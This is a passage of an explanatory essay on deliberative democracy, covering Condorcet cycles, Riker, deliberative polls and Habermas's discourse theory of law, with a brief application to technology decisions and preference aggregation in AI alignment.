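# Deliberative democracy in Habermas and Cohen, and its use for decisions about technology and AI

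## What is deliberative democracy, and what problem does it answer?

Deliberative democracy is a family of theories about what gives laws and policies authority over people who disagree with them. Its central claim is that a law has this authority when free and equal people could justify it to one another by public reasoning, and that counting votes is not enough to establish it. Deliberation here means discussion in which people give and weigh reasons to decide what to do together. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the American philosopher Joshua Cohen wrote the two most influential versions.

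In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, the political theorists Gutmann and Thompson define deliberative democracy by four requirements. Citizens and their representatives must give reasons for their decisions. The people those reasons are addressed to must be able to understand them, so an appeal to private revelation fails. The discussion must end in a decision that binds everyone for a time, and that decision must stay open to challenge.

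Political discussion is much older than the theory of deliberative democracy. Aristotle argued that ordinary citizens debating together could decide better than experts alone, though Athens counted only a small part of its residents as citizens. For centuries afterwards, deliberation meant talk among a few leaders, and writers firmly linked it to mass democracy only in the early twentieth century. The political scientist Joseph Bessette used the phrase "deliberative democracy" in a 1980 essay on the American constitution. Jon Elster contrasted the market with the public forum in 1986, and Bernard Manin argued in 1987 that legitimacy comes from the process by which people form their wills, rather than from wills they already have. In 1989 Cohen proposed an ideal deliberative procedure, a model of free and equal reasoning that real institutions should mirror. Habermas published his theory of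 law in 1992, built on the discourse principle, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discourse. Estlund (1993), in *Who's Afraid of Deliberative Democracy?*, still described deliberative democracy as an emerging ideal with a newly coined name.

### Counting preferences and weighing reasons

The rival idea is aggregation, which combines people's existing preferences into a decision without requiring them to give reasons. A referendum does this, and so does a cost-benefit analysis in which officials estimate what people want, put prices on it and add up the total.

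Gutmann and Thompson concede that aggregation has advantages. It yields a definite result by a method that few people dispute, and nobody needs a neighbour's moral approval for their wishes. Estlund also objects when some legal scholars equate deliberation with reason and aggregation with naked power. A voter who pursues her own ends may have generous ones. A narrower objection still stands, which is that a method that starts from existing preferences also takes the distribution of power behind them as given, and provides no occasion to argue about the preferences or the method.

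Oregon faced this problem in the early 1990s, when a state commission ranked several hundred medical treatments for the state's publicly funded health programme, mainly by cost and benefit. The commission ranked capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, it held community meetings and revised the list, and legislators found more money once they saw which treatments the budget would cut. Gutmann and Thompson consider this a success for deliberation, with two important reservations. The legislature still settled the remaining disagreement by majority vote, and few of the poor citizens who depended on the programme took part in the meetings.

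Deliberation rarely replaces voting. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, calls the realistic arrangement a mixed model, in which people deliberate first and then vote. The deliberation is supposed to add legitimacy, which gives a decision a rightful claim to be obeyed, even by those who disagree with it. The idea is that people who lose can more easily accept a result if others considered their claims on the merits and did not merely outnumber or outbargain them.

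Someone on the losing side of a vote might object to the procedure (officials rushed the vote, or shut people out) or to the content (the decision is unjust or foolish, however fairly the group reached it). Majority rule has defences of both kinds. Kenneth May gave a procedural defence in 1952, when he proved that, for a choice between two options, only majority rule accepts every possible pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to changes in the votes. The defence by results uses the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which shows that a large majority is very probably right if voters judge independently and each is right more often than chance. Deliberative democrats also disagree about whether a good procedure is enough to justify a decision. On Estlund's reading, the philosopher David Gauthier held that the right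 sort of deliberation makes its outcome just, with no further standard to meet. Estlund thinks that deliberators are making judgements, which can be true or false. Gutmann and Thompson also reject procedure as the only standard, because they think no method of deciding should be able to justify a war of aggression.

### A majority that goes round in a circle

May's proof covers two options. With three, majority voting can fail to produce a winner, as Condorcet also found. Suppose three voters must decide whether to ban a risky new technology, license it or allow it freely. Voter 1 fears accidents. Voter 2 wants the benefits under supervision and thinks a ban would waste too much. Voter 3 wants open access but would prefer a ban to licences, which she expects a few large firms to capture.

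| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Ban | License | Allow |
| Voter 2 | License | Allow | Ban |
| Voter 3 | Allow | Ban | License |

Now put the options to the vote in pairs.

| Pair | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or license | Voters 1 and 3 for ban, voter 2 for license | Ban, 2 to 1 |
| License or allow | Voters 1 and 2 for license, voter 3 for allow | License, 2 to 1 |
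| Allow or ban | Voters 2 and 3 for allow, voter 1 for ban | Allow, 2 to 1 |

Each voter ranks the three options consistently, but the group prefers ban to license, license to allow, and allow to ban, so it has no consistent ranking. No option is a Condorcet winner, meaning one that no other option can defeat in a pairwise vote. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the result. If the group first votes between ban and license, then puts the winner against allow, it ends with allow. Starting with license against allow leads to ban, and starting with allow against ban leads to license.

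The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem goes beyond pairwise voting. He proved that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can do all five of the following: accept all possible individual rankings, always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator.

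*Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) identifies three claims in the political argument of *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), by the American political scientist William Riker: majorities may cycle; even where they do not, different voting methods can pick different winners from the same preferences; and politicians who understand this can manipulate the outcome. One of Riker's illustrations concerned scientists, with no election to win, who had ranked possible spacecraft trajectories. When analysts applied four voting methods to those rankings, two methods favoured one set of trajectories and two favoured another, while plurality voting would have chosen a third.

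Riker concluded that a social choice depends partly on the voting method, and that usually nobody can tell how much. If so, "the will of the people" refers to nothing definite. In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) summarise him as holding that democracy cannot be an efficient way to promote the common good, and at best offers a chance to change rulers without violence. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2013), Riker looked to constitutional limits as the main defence against populist excess, and hoped that citizens would learn the "emptiness of the populist interpretation of voting".

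Riker thought majority cycles were almost universal, though hard to detect. Later work mostly suggests that they are rare in elections. *BallotRank* (2026) examines 538 American ranked-choice elections and finds a Condorcet winner in all but two. One documented exception is a 2022 contest for school director in Oakland, the subject of *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023). List explains that older calculations made cycles seem common because they assumed that every possible ranking is equally likely. In a large electorate, even a slight systematic departure from that assumption can push the probability of a cycle towards zero.

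Two points still favour Riker. First, *BallotRank* finds a Condorcet winner in only about 74 per cent of 22,309 online polls, though some of the rest may be ties. The polls with a winner averaged 33 ballots over nine options, so a small body choosing among many options is probably more likely to lack a Condorcet winner than a national electorate. Second, Riker's point about methods holds even though cycles are rare. *BallotRank* discusses two American elections in which instant-runoff counting did not elect the Condorcet winner.

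### The deliberative reply

Riker's argument treats voters' rankings as fixed, but deliberation may change them. Miller (1992), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, argued that discussion tends to produce what the economist Duncan Black had called single-peaked preferences. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, developed this idea to propose a way of reconciling the two traditions.

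Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed on one line, the same for all voters, so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. In the example, the natural order is ban, license, allow. Voters 1 and 2 fit this order, but voter 3 does not, because she ranks allow first and ban second, with the middle option last. Suppose she learns in discussion that a licensing scheme could be open to small laboratories, and now ranks allow first, license second and ban third. License then beats ban with the votes of 2 and 3, and beats allow with the votes of 1 and 2, so the cycle disappears even though nobody has changed their first choice. Black proved more generally that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner.

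This is much easier to achieve through discussion than unanimity, because people need to agree only on what their disagreement is about. For instance, people deliberating about energy may come to see a trade-off between cost and environmental damage, learn that coal, gas and wind lie along it in that order, and then each choose a point on it.

Testing this requires people who have deliberated, and most of the evidence comes from mini-publics, small groups of citizens who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers usually choose the members by lot (sortition), with adjustments so that the group resembles the population. The Deliberative Poll, designed by the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues, is similar. Researchers interview a random sample of roughly 130 to 350 people, send them balanced briefing papers, bring them together for a weekend of small-group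 discussion and questions to experts, and then repeat the interview. Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, says participants must meet as moral equals, exchange reasons, consider evidence and stay open to changing their minds. At the event that a writer for Democracy Journal attended, participants filled in surveys at the end but did not vote, because no political authority was waiting for their judgement.

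In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues used nine such polls covering thirteen issues. For each issue, they found the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line, before and after the weekend. That share rose by an average of 0.101, about ten percentage points. The change differed sharply between issues that had received little public attention (electricity policy in Texas, tax sharing around New Haven) and well-known ones (the British monarchy, the Australian republic, New Haven's airport). The last two columns cover only the ten issues with usable knowledge tests.

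| Public attention | Issues | Share before | Change | Change, better informed | Change, less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 | +0.081 | −0.106 |

Agreement about the best option rose on only four of the thirteen issues, so participants did not simply converge on the same answer. An experiment inside the New Haven poll, which varied the order of topics, suggests that the discussion itself caused most of the change in opinion. On tax sharing, opinions changed largely or entirely while each group was discussing that topic.

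Still, the finding falls well short of refuting Riker. All thirteen issues already had a Condorcet winner before deliberation, so the polls include no case in which deliberation produced a winner where there had been none, though it did change which option won on eight issues. On the well-known issues there was no overall gain, and less informed participants moved further from arranging the options along a common line. Riker had conceded that discussion could produce single-peaked preferences, but only on matters of minor importance. List and colleagues reply, fairly, that an issue's importance is different from the attention it gets, but a technology that is both important and constantly in the news would be among the issues where they found no overall gain. List adds that nobody knows whether the effect would extend to a whole electorate.

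Ottonelli and Porello raise the more basic objection that agreement on a single dimension is itself very demanding and hostile to pluralism. Voter 3 shows why this has some force. Her worry about licences concerned corporate power, whereas the line from ban to allow measures caution. There is no problem if she joins the line because discussion corrected a mistake about how licences work. But if she joins because the others treat corporate power as irrelevant, the group has become consistent by dropping a legitimate reason. One answer, which List takes from the economist Amartya Sen, is that weaker patterns than a single line also prevent cycles. For instance, it is enough that every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks last. But it is harder to explain why discussion should produce such patterns. In computer simulations by Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness,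 and Coherent Aggregation*, deliberation among agents strongly biased towards their own opinions tended to create inconsistent group preferences. Simulated agents are not citizens, but it is not unusual for people to be strongly attached to their own opinions.

Cycles seem to be rare in elections, so the case for deliberation probably depends less on avoiding them than on legitimacy, the idea that people are owed reasons for the decisions they must live under.

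### Decisions about technology

This demand arises in several choices about technology. A society has to decide which aims to pursue, such as cheaper energy or longer lives, how much risk to accept for them, and who should bear that risk. It has to choose the means, such as a ban, a licence, a safety standard or one design over another. It also has to settle who decides, which might be a parliament, a regulator, a company or the people the technology affects. Expert knowledge helps most with choosing the means and estimating the risks, but it is not enough to determine what a benefit is worth or whether one group may impose a danger on another.

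Artificial intelligence brings all of these together. AI alignment is the work of choosing goals and values for AI systems and making the systems act on them. Much of that choice currently lies with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Condorcet's problem arises here too, because developers train models partly on people's rankings of alternative answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least three people ranking, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the options approaches one exponentially as the number of options grows. The proof assumes a symmetry that real opinions may well lack, and a cycle somewhere in a long list need not involve the best answers.

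## What makes a law legitimate, according to Habermas?

If a majority owes reasons to the people it outvotes, a theory of legitimacy has to specify which reasons are good enough. Jürgen Habermas, who died on 14 March 2026 at the age of 96, according to The Irish Times' *Jürgen Habermas obituary* (2026), looked for the answer in ordinary speech. His theory has three parts: an account of what people do when they talk (1981), an account of moral argument (from 1983), and the theory of law in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). The later parts draw on the earlier ones, so a weakness in his account of speech can also affect his theory of law.

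### Speech that aims at agreement

Habermas thinks that whenever someone speaks, she claims that what she says is true, that it is right by shared norms, and that she means it. He calls these validity claims, and listeners can challenge any of them. Suppose an energy company's engineer tells a town meeting that the town should allow a power plant beside a river because the plant will not harm the river. A listener might deny that the river will be safe. She might accept the science but ask what right the company has to demand this of the town. Or she might doubt that the engineer believes her own words. By speaking, the engineer implicitly guarantees that she could give good reasons if someone asked, and her listeners are free to answer yes or no.

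People engage in communicative action when they coordinate their actions by reaching agreement on such claims. In strategic action, someone tries to influence others to get the result she wants, whether or not they have reason to agree. The company acts strategically if it threatens to close another plant in the town. It also acts strategically if it holds a consultation after privately settling the outcome, which works only because residents believe the company wants to reach an agreement with them. Habermas concluded from cases like this that speech aimed at agreement is the original use of language, and that strategic speech is parasitic on it.

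Baynes (2026), in *Habermas's Case for Democracy*, gives the example of a promise to meet someone at a café. The person making the promise treats the other as able to accept it, decline it, or ask whether it is sincere. This assumes little about what a person is, but it gives Habermas a standard for criticising society that people already rely on whenever they talk, so he does not need one from outside.

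The argument has well-known gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, most commentators think that Habermas never proved that strategic speech depends on communicative speech, partly because he defined his technical terms in a way that presupposed this dependence. Joseph Heath thinks a different argument can support the conclusion, while Steinhoff thinks communicative speech depends on strategic speech. People also seem able to understand a demand without knowing what would justify it, in which case understanding one another does not commit them to agreeing on norms. The later steps of the argument may need only the weaker premise that people take on certain commitments when they argue with each other, as opposed to threatening or deceiving each other. But then anyone who declines to argue avoids those commitments.

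### The rules of discourse

When a listener says no and the engineer answers with evidence, the two have moved into what Habermas calls discourse, meaning argument in which people test a disputed claim by reasons alone. Discourse has rules. Some are rules of logic and consistent usage. Others concern honesty: participants should assert only what they believe, and should justify it on request or explain why they will not. A further group protects the argument from coercion and inequality, and here Habermas borrowed a sample from Robert Alexy's work on practical discourse:

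1. Anyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
2. Anyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs.
3. Nobody may use coercion, internal or external, to stop a speaker from exercising these rights.

Habermas finds such rules by looking for performative contradictions, in which the content of a statement conflicts with the act of making it. The philosopher G. E. Moore's example was "It is raining but I don't believe it". The chair of the town meeting would contradict herself in a similar way if she argued that its conclusion must be well founded because she silenced everyone who objected. Habermas uses the test only to identify the rules, whereas his colleague Karl-Otto Apel hoped it would provide an ultimate foundation for ethics.

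No real meeting satisfies these conditions, but Kavoulakos explains in *Constitutional state and democracy* that people who argue in earnest have to assume that the conditions hold. He agrees with the philosopher Albrecht Wellmer that the ideal is incoherent as a goal, since people who were completely transparent to each other would not need to communicate. The conditions are more useful as grounds for complaint. A resident who never received the safety report can object that she had no chance to question it, without believing that any meeting could be perfect.

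### (D), (U) and a derivation that fails

In 1983 Habermas proposed two principles for deciding which norms are valid. Under the discourse principle (D), a norm can claim validity only if it has, or could have, "the approval of all in their capacity as participants in a practical discourse". Participants test norms with the universalization principle (U). A norm passes if "all affected can accept the consequences and the side effects" that its general observance "can be anticipated to have for the satisfaction of everyone's interests", and if they prefer these effects to those of known alternatives. Habermas compared (U) to the principle of induction, since participants use it to get from everyone's interests to a general norm, much as scientists use induction to get from observations to a general law.

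Habermas planned to derive (U) from the rules of discourse together with a weak idea of what it means to justify a norm, and then to infer (D) from (U). In 1992 he reversed the order. (D) became broader and weaker, covering legal norms as well as moral ones. It now held that the only valid action norms are those "to which all possibly affected persons could agree as participants in rational discourse". (U) became the specifically moral principle, and Habermas strengthened it. Under its later form, a norm is valid when everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, its foreseeable effects "for the interests and value-orientations of each individual".

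Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, defends the two principles in three steps. First, he imagines people who have lost their shared moral background but still want to settle their conflicts by reasoning. They still reliably share the practice of deliberation, and (D) states what is needed to justify a norm using that practice alone. Second, they adopt (U) as a working proposal for applying (D). Third, the theorist tries to show that (U) is more than a local habit by deriving it from four assumptions that everyone makes in arguing: nobody with a relevant contribution is excluded, all have an equal chance to contribute, participants mean what they say, and only the better reasons persuade them to accept or reject a claim. Habermas argues that under these conditions, only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests can prevail.

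That last inference is the weak point. Suppose everyone at the town meeting speaks freely, honestly and on equal terms, and most of them argue that the right norm is the one with the greatest total benefit, even if a few households downstream lose heavily. They have not broken any rule of discourse. The households can refuse to agree, but the derivation had to show that their refusal makes the norm invalid. An equal right to speak does not guarantee that everyone's interests count equally in the result. Habermas stresses this difference himself when he answers the charge that his argument is circular. He says that the presuppositions of argument impose duties on people as arguers, and that these are not yet moral duties. This reply avoids the circularity but makes it harder to get from the premises to a moral conclusion.

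According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither Habermas's critics nor his followers think the logical derivation of (U) succeeds, with the possible exception of William Rehg. He gradually retreated to presenting (U) as an inference to the best explanation and kept adding stronger premises. Seyla Benhabib had suggested the more direct course of dropping (U) as redundant and supporting (D) with openly moral premises of universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity.

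The failure does not directly undermine Habermas's theory of law, because the 1992 version bases law on the discourse principle (D) without relying on the universalization principle (U). Kavoulakos thinks it still weakens the theory, since the moral and democratic principles both come from the same idea of uncoerced agreement. If that idea cannot by itself explain why agreement makes a moral norm valid, it probably cannot explain why agreement makes a law valid either.

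### Can one person, or one culture, run the test?

Immanuel Kant thought that each person could test a moral rule alone, by asking whether she could will it as a law for everyone. Habermas wants everyone concerned to carry out the test together. He argues that Kant could trust a person to imagine this alone only because Kant overlooked how far traditions shape people's identities. In a society with many ways of life, each person has to examine the rule from her own understanding of herself and the world, and be willing to revise how she describes herself and others.

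McMahon objects that "together" is ambiguous. It might mean that people judge separately and reach the same judgement, in which case each could have judged alone. Or it might mean that they form a single joint judgement, with everyone waiting until the others have decided, but then nobody has a reason to judge from her own perspective. A joint judgement would also make it impossible to violate a valid norm, because the first person to deviate would withdraw the agreement that made it valid. Another difficulty is practical, since a norm may affect people not yet born, and the participants have to imagine what those who are absent would say. If two people may represent everyone else, it is hard to see why one person could not.

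This seriously weakens the claim that actual discussion is part of what makes a norm valid. It does less to weaken the more modest claim that discussion is usually better evidence of other people's interests than imagining them. A planner may assume that local anglers care about fish stocks, but learn only by talking to them that they mind losing one particular stretch of bank. Future generations can't take part in a discussion, so this evidence is missing for them.

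According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the critical theorist Amy Allen objects that the case for (D) and (U) relies on a theory of modernization as a learning process, which commits Habermas to a progressive view of history with European modernity as the more developed stage. Habermas replies that people in all cultures argue, at least informally, and that no other practice serves the same purpose, so he considers (D) neutral. He admits that (U) might conceal European prejudices and relies on its derivation from universal presuppositions to remove the suspicion. But hardly anyone accepts that derivation, and in the same essay he concedes that the case for (U) needs support from modernization theory, which is what Allen objects to.

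So her charge seems strong against (U) but is weaker against (D), because people under colonial rule can use (D) to object that they never had the chance to agree to the rules, wherever the principle came from. The claim that all societies practise argument is also officially open to evidence, since Habermas treats his accounts of such practices as hypotheses that research could refute. But Jørgen Pedersen complains that it is still unclear what would refute them.

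### From valid norms to legitimate laws

Agreement on a moral norm does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Habermas thinks morality lost its strongest motive when people stopped expecting salvation, and that moral insight alone has only the weak force of good reasons. Settling every conflict by argument would also exhaust even well-meaning people. Kavoulakos describes law as the complement to morality that solves both problems. It backs a limited set of rules with sanctions, and leaves people free to obey from conviction or merely to avoid a penalty. Law is therefore valid in two senses. It is in force as a social fact, and it is presented as deserving obedience because free and equal people could have produced it by reasoning together. The title *Between Facts and Norms* refers to the tension between the two.

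Applying (D) to law gives the principle of democracy. Statutes may claim legitimacy only if they "can meet with the assent of all citizens in a discursive process of legislation", and law must also set up that process, for instance through rules about elections and parliamentary debate. The group whose agreement counts therefore changes from everyone a norm might affect, under (D), to citizens. If the company builds its plant a mile from the border, (D) includes the neighbouring country's residents, whom the plant might endanger, but the principle of democracy does not.

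Habermas's standard of assent by all citizens does not require a unanimous vote. On Baynes's reading, legitimacy rests on the expectation that well-designed institutions will produce reasonable outcomes, though they may not in a given case. These institutions have to let reasons from informal public debate shape formal decisions, an arrangement known as the two-track model. In *Religion in the Public Sphere*, Habermas accepts majority votes if fair deliberation comes first. He thinks majority rule turns into repression when the majority refuses to offer reasons that the losing minority can follow and assess by its own standards.

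Habermas's account answers part of Riker's argument that "the will of the people" refers to nothing definite, because it does not base legitimacy mainly on how well a vote expresses such a will. It does not answer the further doubt, held by Riker's followers, that there is any common good or equal interest of all for the public's reasons to be about.

### Four questions about one power plant

Lawmakers rarely face a purely moral question. Habermas distinguishes pragmatic, ethical and moral questions, and adds bargaining for conflicts that no shared reason can resolve. He uses "ethical" for questions about what is good for a person or a community, and "moral" for questions about what is just to everyone. The proposal for a plant beside the river raises all three kinds of question, as well as conflicts that require bargaining.

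| Issue | In the power plant case | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Which site and cooling system would supply the electricity most cheaply and safely? | Evidence about means, once the aims are given |
| Ethical | Does the valley want to remain a farming region or become an industrial one? | The community's understanding of itself and how it wants to live |
| Moral | May the country impose the risk of an accident on people who will use little of the electricity? | Reasons that everyone affected could accept |
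| Bargaining | How much of the plant's tax revenue should the town receive? | A compromise reached on fair terms |

The pragmatic question tends to lead back to the others, because it has a definite answer only after people have settled how much to spend on safety. The ethical question can have different good answers in different valleys. In bargaining, people may act strategically and accept a deal for different reasons, so they must justify to each other the terms on which they bargain, even when they cannot agree on reasons for the result. A town that would go bankrupt without the plant cannot easily refuse it, so its agreement is weak evidence that the deal was fair.

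Habermas gives moral questions absolute priority. If it is unjust to place this risk on the people downstream, then neither the valley's wish to industrialise nor a large payment to the town can outweigh the injustice. The philosophers Charles Taylor and Martin Seel argue instead that ideas of the good come before ideas of the right.

Other critics, including Benhabib, Thomas McCarthy and Hilary Putnam, deny that the line between ethical and moral questions is sharp. The example gives them some support. If a minority regards the river as sacred, that belief seems ethical because it belongs to one community's way of life, but it also counts in the moral test, because the later version of (U) requires participants to consider a norm's effects on each person's value-orientations as well as her interests. Habermas acknowledged a remnant of the good at the core of the right and did not think it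 threatened his distinction. Still, the classification matters a great deal, because a moral objection can block the plant, while an ethical one is weighed against other considerations.

### Why rights and popular sovereignty need each other

Habermas argues that individual rights and popular lawmaking presuppose each other, so neither has priority. He calls this the co-originality of private autonomy (the individual's protected freedom) and public autonomy (citizens' power to make law together). He is responding to liberals, who have tended to treat rights as limits that no majority may cross, and to republicans, in the older sense of the word, who treat the people's lawmaking as the source of all law. If rights come first, someone other than the people has to decide what they are, and if the people's will comes first, a majority might vote the rights away.

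Baynes sets out Habermas's argument in two steps. The first is that large modern societies have no plausible alternative to enacted law for coordinating strangers, and that such law gives people individual rights, including the right to say no and the right not to justify themselves. The second is that these rights have almost no content until someone specifies them. A right to property does not settle whether the state may run a power line from a new plant across a farmer's field, or what equal treatment requires when it compensates her. Citizens have to work this out in public deliberation. That deliberation also depends on rights, because nobody would have grounds to presume that a debate about the plant was reasonable if the government could imprison those who spoke against it.

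The formal version applies (D) to the characteristic form of modern law and asks what rights citizens must grant each other if they want to regulate their common life legitimately. Habermas's answer has five parts:

1. the greatest possible equal individual liberties;
2. membership in the legal community;
3. the ability to enforce one's rights in law;
4. equal opportunities to take part in making law;
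5. living conditions that are socially, technologically and ecologically secure enough for people to use the other rights.

Habermas describes the first three as placeholders that citizens must interpret for their own circumstances, because he does not want philosophers to write the constitution for them.

Several critics think that the argument cannot support everything on this list. Wellmer points out that individual freedom sometimes includes the right to act irrationally, which cannot follow from the conditions of rational communication. Charles Larmore thinks that rights need an independent moral principle of respect for persons, and Cohen denies that (D) amounts to a requirement of equal liberty. On Baynes's reading, Habermas can reply to Wellmer that the right to be unreasonable comes from law, which releases people from having to give reasons.

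Equality is harder to account for. Baynes says that Habermas relies mainly on history to show that the legal form includes equal liberties for all. But history can show only that modern legal systems came to promise equal liberty, not that a system which gave women or a religious minority fewer liberties would be illegitimate. (D) could explain why it would be, because the disadvantaged group would have good reason to withhold agreement. However, (D) would then have moral content, because it would make each affected person's refusal equally decisive, and this is close to the principle of respect that Larmore thought was missing.

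The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a related tension. Habermas calls the principle of democracy "morally freestanding", yet he also holds that legitimate laws must not contradict basic moral principles. He answers that morality enters law from within, through basic rights. The charge that the theory depends on a moral premise looks largely correct. The premise is widely shared, and many people would accept the theory more readily if Habermas stated it openly. But he would then lose the hope of convincing a moral sceptic merely by examining what the sceptic does when arguing.

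### Habermas and Rawls on public reason

The American philosopher John Rawls started from moral ideas about free and equal citizens. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how people with opposed religions and philosophies could support the same just constitution. His answer relied on public reason, meaning the reasons that citizens can offer one another despite those differences. These reasons draw on a political conception of justice that does not depend on any "comprehensive doctrine", such as a religion or a philosophy of life as a whole. Habermas puts less weight than Rawls on fixing the content of public reasons in advance and more on the procedure. For him, public reasons are those that can survive open argument among everyone concerned.

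In 1995, as Kędziora recounts, Habermas criticised Rawls's book in *The Journal of Philosophy*, Rawls replied, and Habermas responded in a collection of essays the following year. Habermas shared Rawls's aims and most of his conclusions, but objected that Rawls designed the basic norms of society himself, leaving citizens too little to decide, and put liberal rights ahead of democratic participation. Rawls answered that Habermas's theory was a comprehensive doctrine because it depended on a contested philosophy of meaning and communication.

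Neither criticism is conclusive. Habermas's five kinds of rights also seem to be designed in advance, even if citizens fill in the details. Rawls's charge is inconclusive because a theory of democracy can have controversial philosophical premises without imposing them on anyone. A Catholic and an atheist can live under the same constitution while both reject Habermas's theory of language, but the atheist would have reason to object to a constitution that rested on Catholic doctrine.

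Habermas and Rawls also differed over religious arguments in politics. In 1997 Rawls relaxed his position to let citizens give religious reasons in political discussion at any time, provided they also gave sufficient political reasons in due course. Habermas thinks this still asks too much of ordinary citizens, some of whom lack the knowledge or imagination to find secular equivalents for their beliefs. More importantly, many believers think they ought to base their decisions about justice on their faith. He argues that a state that protects religious ways of life cannot require these citizens to separate their political reasoning from their faith when they enter a public debate.

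Habermas therefore restricts religious reasons only within state institutions. In informal public debate, people may argue in religious language without translating it into secular terms. In parliaments, courts, ministries and administrations, only secular reasons count, so someone must first translate religious contributions into generally accessible language. He would even have parliamentary rules empower the presiding officer to strike religious justifications from the minutes. Habermas wants non-religious citizens to help with the translation and to take seriously the possibility that a religious argument contains a truth they have missed. Nicholas Wolterstorff would abolish the restriction altogether. Habermas objects that a religious majority could then govern on the basis of its faith alone.

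It is doubtful that this is an alternative to Rawls. Finlayson reports in *Rawls and Habermas on Religion and Public Reason* that virtually all commentators find the two positions essentially the same, and he thinks Habermas's objections don't apply to Rawls's view, properly understood. Rawls did not apply his restrictions to the background culture, where people talk outside official politics. The clearest remaining difference is that Rawls asks citizens to think of themselves ideally as if they were legislators, while Habermas demands secular reasons only from people who hold public office or stand for it. Habermas's rule is easier on most believers, but a devout person who cannot separate her politics from her faith would find it very hard to serve in parliament, though she could still speak at a town meeting.

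Translating religious claims into secular ones is also less straightforward than Habermas suggests. He cites German Christian groups who opposed stem-cell research and turned the statement that God created man in his own image into the claim that an embryo fertilised outside the body has human rights. Secular citizens can debate the second statement without accepting the first, as translation is meant to allow, but a believer may reasonably feel that it leaves out her reason. Rees argues that no such translations are possible. Critics also disagree about whether the arrangement is harder on religious or secular citizens. Allen thinks it still favours secular citizens, who never have to translate their own convictions. Cristina Lafont thinks it is harder on them, because Habermas expects committed atheists to adopt an agnostic attitude towards religious claims for the sake of political cooperation.

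## How does Habermas connect citizens, experts and the state?

Under Habermas's principle of democracy, a law is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a process of public reasoning. But citizens often depend on experts to tell them what a law would do, and on officials to carry it out. Habermas began working on this problem almost thirty years before *Between Facts and Norms*, in essays about science and technology. *Emancipation in the Industrial Age* (Voskuhl, 2014) sets this work in the early Cold War and cites the historian Matthew Specter, who thinks that atomic scientists campaigning in public gave Habermas his model of how scientists could challenge technocracy, meaning rule by experts or the treatment of political questions as purely technical.

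### Three models of science and politics

Habermas wrote an essay comparing three models of how science and politics work together. Sager (2007) dates it to 1963 in *Habermas’ Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*.

The decisionist model goes back to Max Weber, who separated facts from values. On this view, experts can work out how to reach a goal and what must be given up for it, but no argument can conclusively show that one goal is better than another. Politicians therefore have to choose the goals, and experts serve the politicians.

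The technocratic model reverses this relationship. As scientific methods of planning improve, politicians have fewer and fewer choices to make, until they merely carry out what experts have found necessary. Habermas was answering a "technocracy thesis" of the 1960s, a largely conservative position in favor of the spread of scientific reason and expert rule into more and more of social life. Honneth discusses this thesis in *The Critique of Power*.

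In the pragmatistic model, which Habermas named after John Dewey's pragmatism, experts and politicians question each other. New techniques change what people want, which in turn affects which techniques researchers look for, so neither side can do its work alone.

| Model | Experts | Politicians | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisionist | Advise on means | Choose the goals, without being able to prove them right | Elects leaders, then leaves the decisions to them |
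| Technocratic | Find the best solution | Carry it out | Has almost nothing left to decide |
| Pragmatistic | Explain what is possible and study what others ask for | Revise their goals in the light of what is possible | Debates the needs and goals that guide the other two |

Suppose a government is considering nuclear power. Under the decisionist model, physicists estimate the risk of an accident and the minister decides whether the electricity is worth that risk. Under the technocratic model, analysts calculate the cheapest way to meet the forecast demand, and the minister signs the order. Under the pragmatistic model, citizens who learn how long the waste stays dangerous might decide to use less electricity or press for research on storage. The results of that research might change their minds again.

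Habermas objects to decisionism because people do reason about goals. Someone who learns what achieving a goal would require, or whom it would hurt, can have good grounds for giving it up. He objects to technocracy because no calculation can determine how safe is safe enough. Both models make public deliberation unnecessary, since decisionism treats goals as beyond argument and technocracy leaves none to discuss. Habermas admitted that the conditions for the pragmatistic model were largely missing. Governments kept military research secret, and most citizens had withdrawn from politics.

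Whether the pragmatistic model also produces better policy is a separate question. Sager surveyed the Swiss cantons about how they try to prevent alcohol abuse. Cantons where administrators dominated had broad and adequate programmes, while output was higher where either scientists or politicians had a lot of influence. The best combination overall was a dominant administration with close ties to scientists, which is nearer to technocracy than to the model Habermas preferred. This is fairly weak evidence against him, since it covers one policy field in one country. Sager also defines the pragmatistic model as cooperation between politicians and administrators, which leaves out public debate, Habermas's main reason for preferring the model.

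### How practical questions come to look technical

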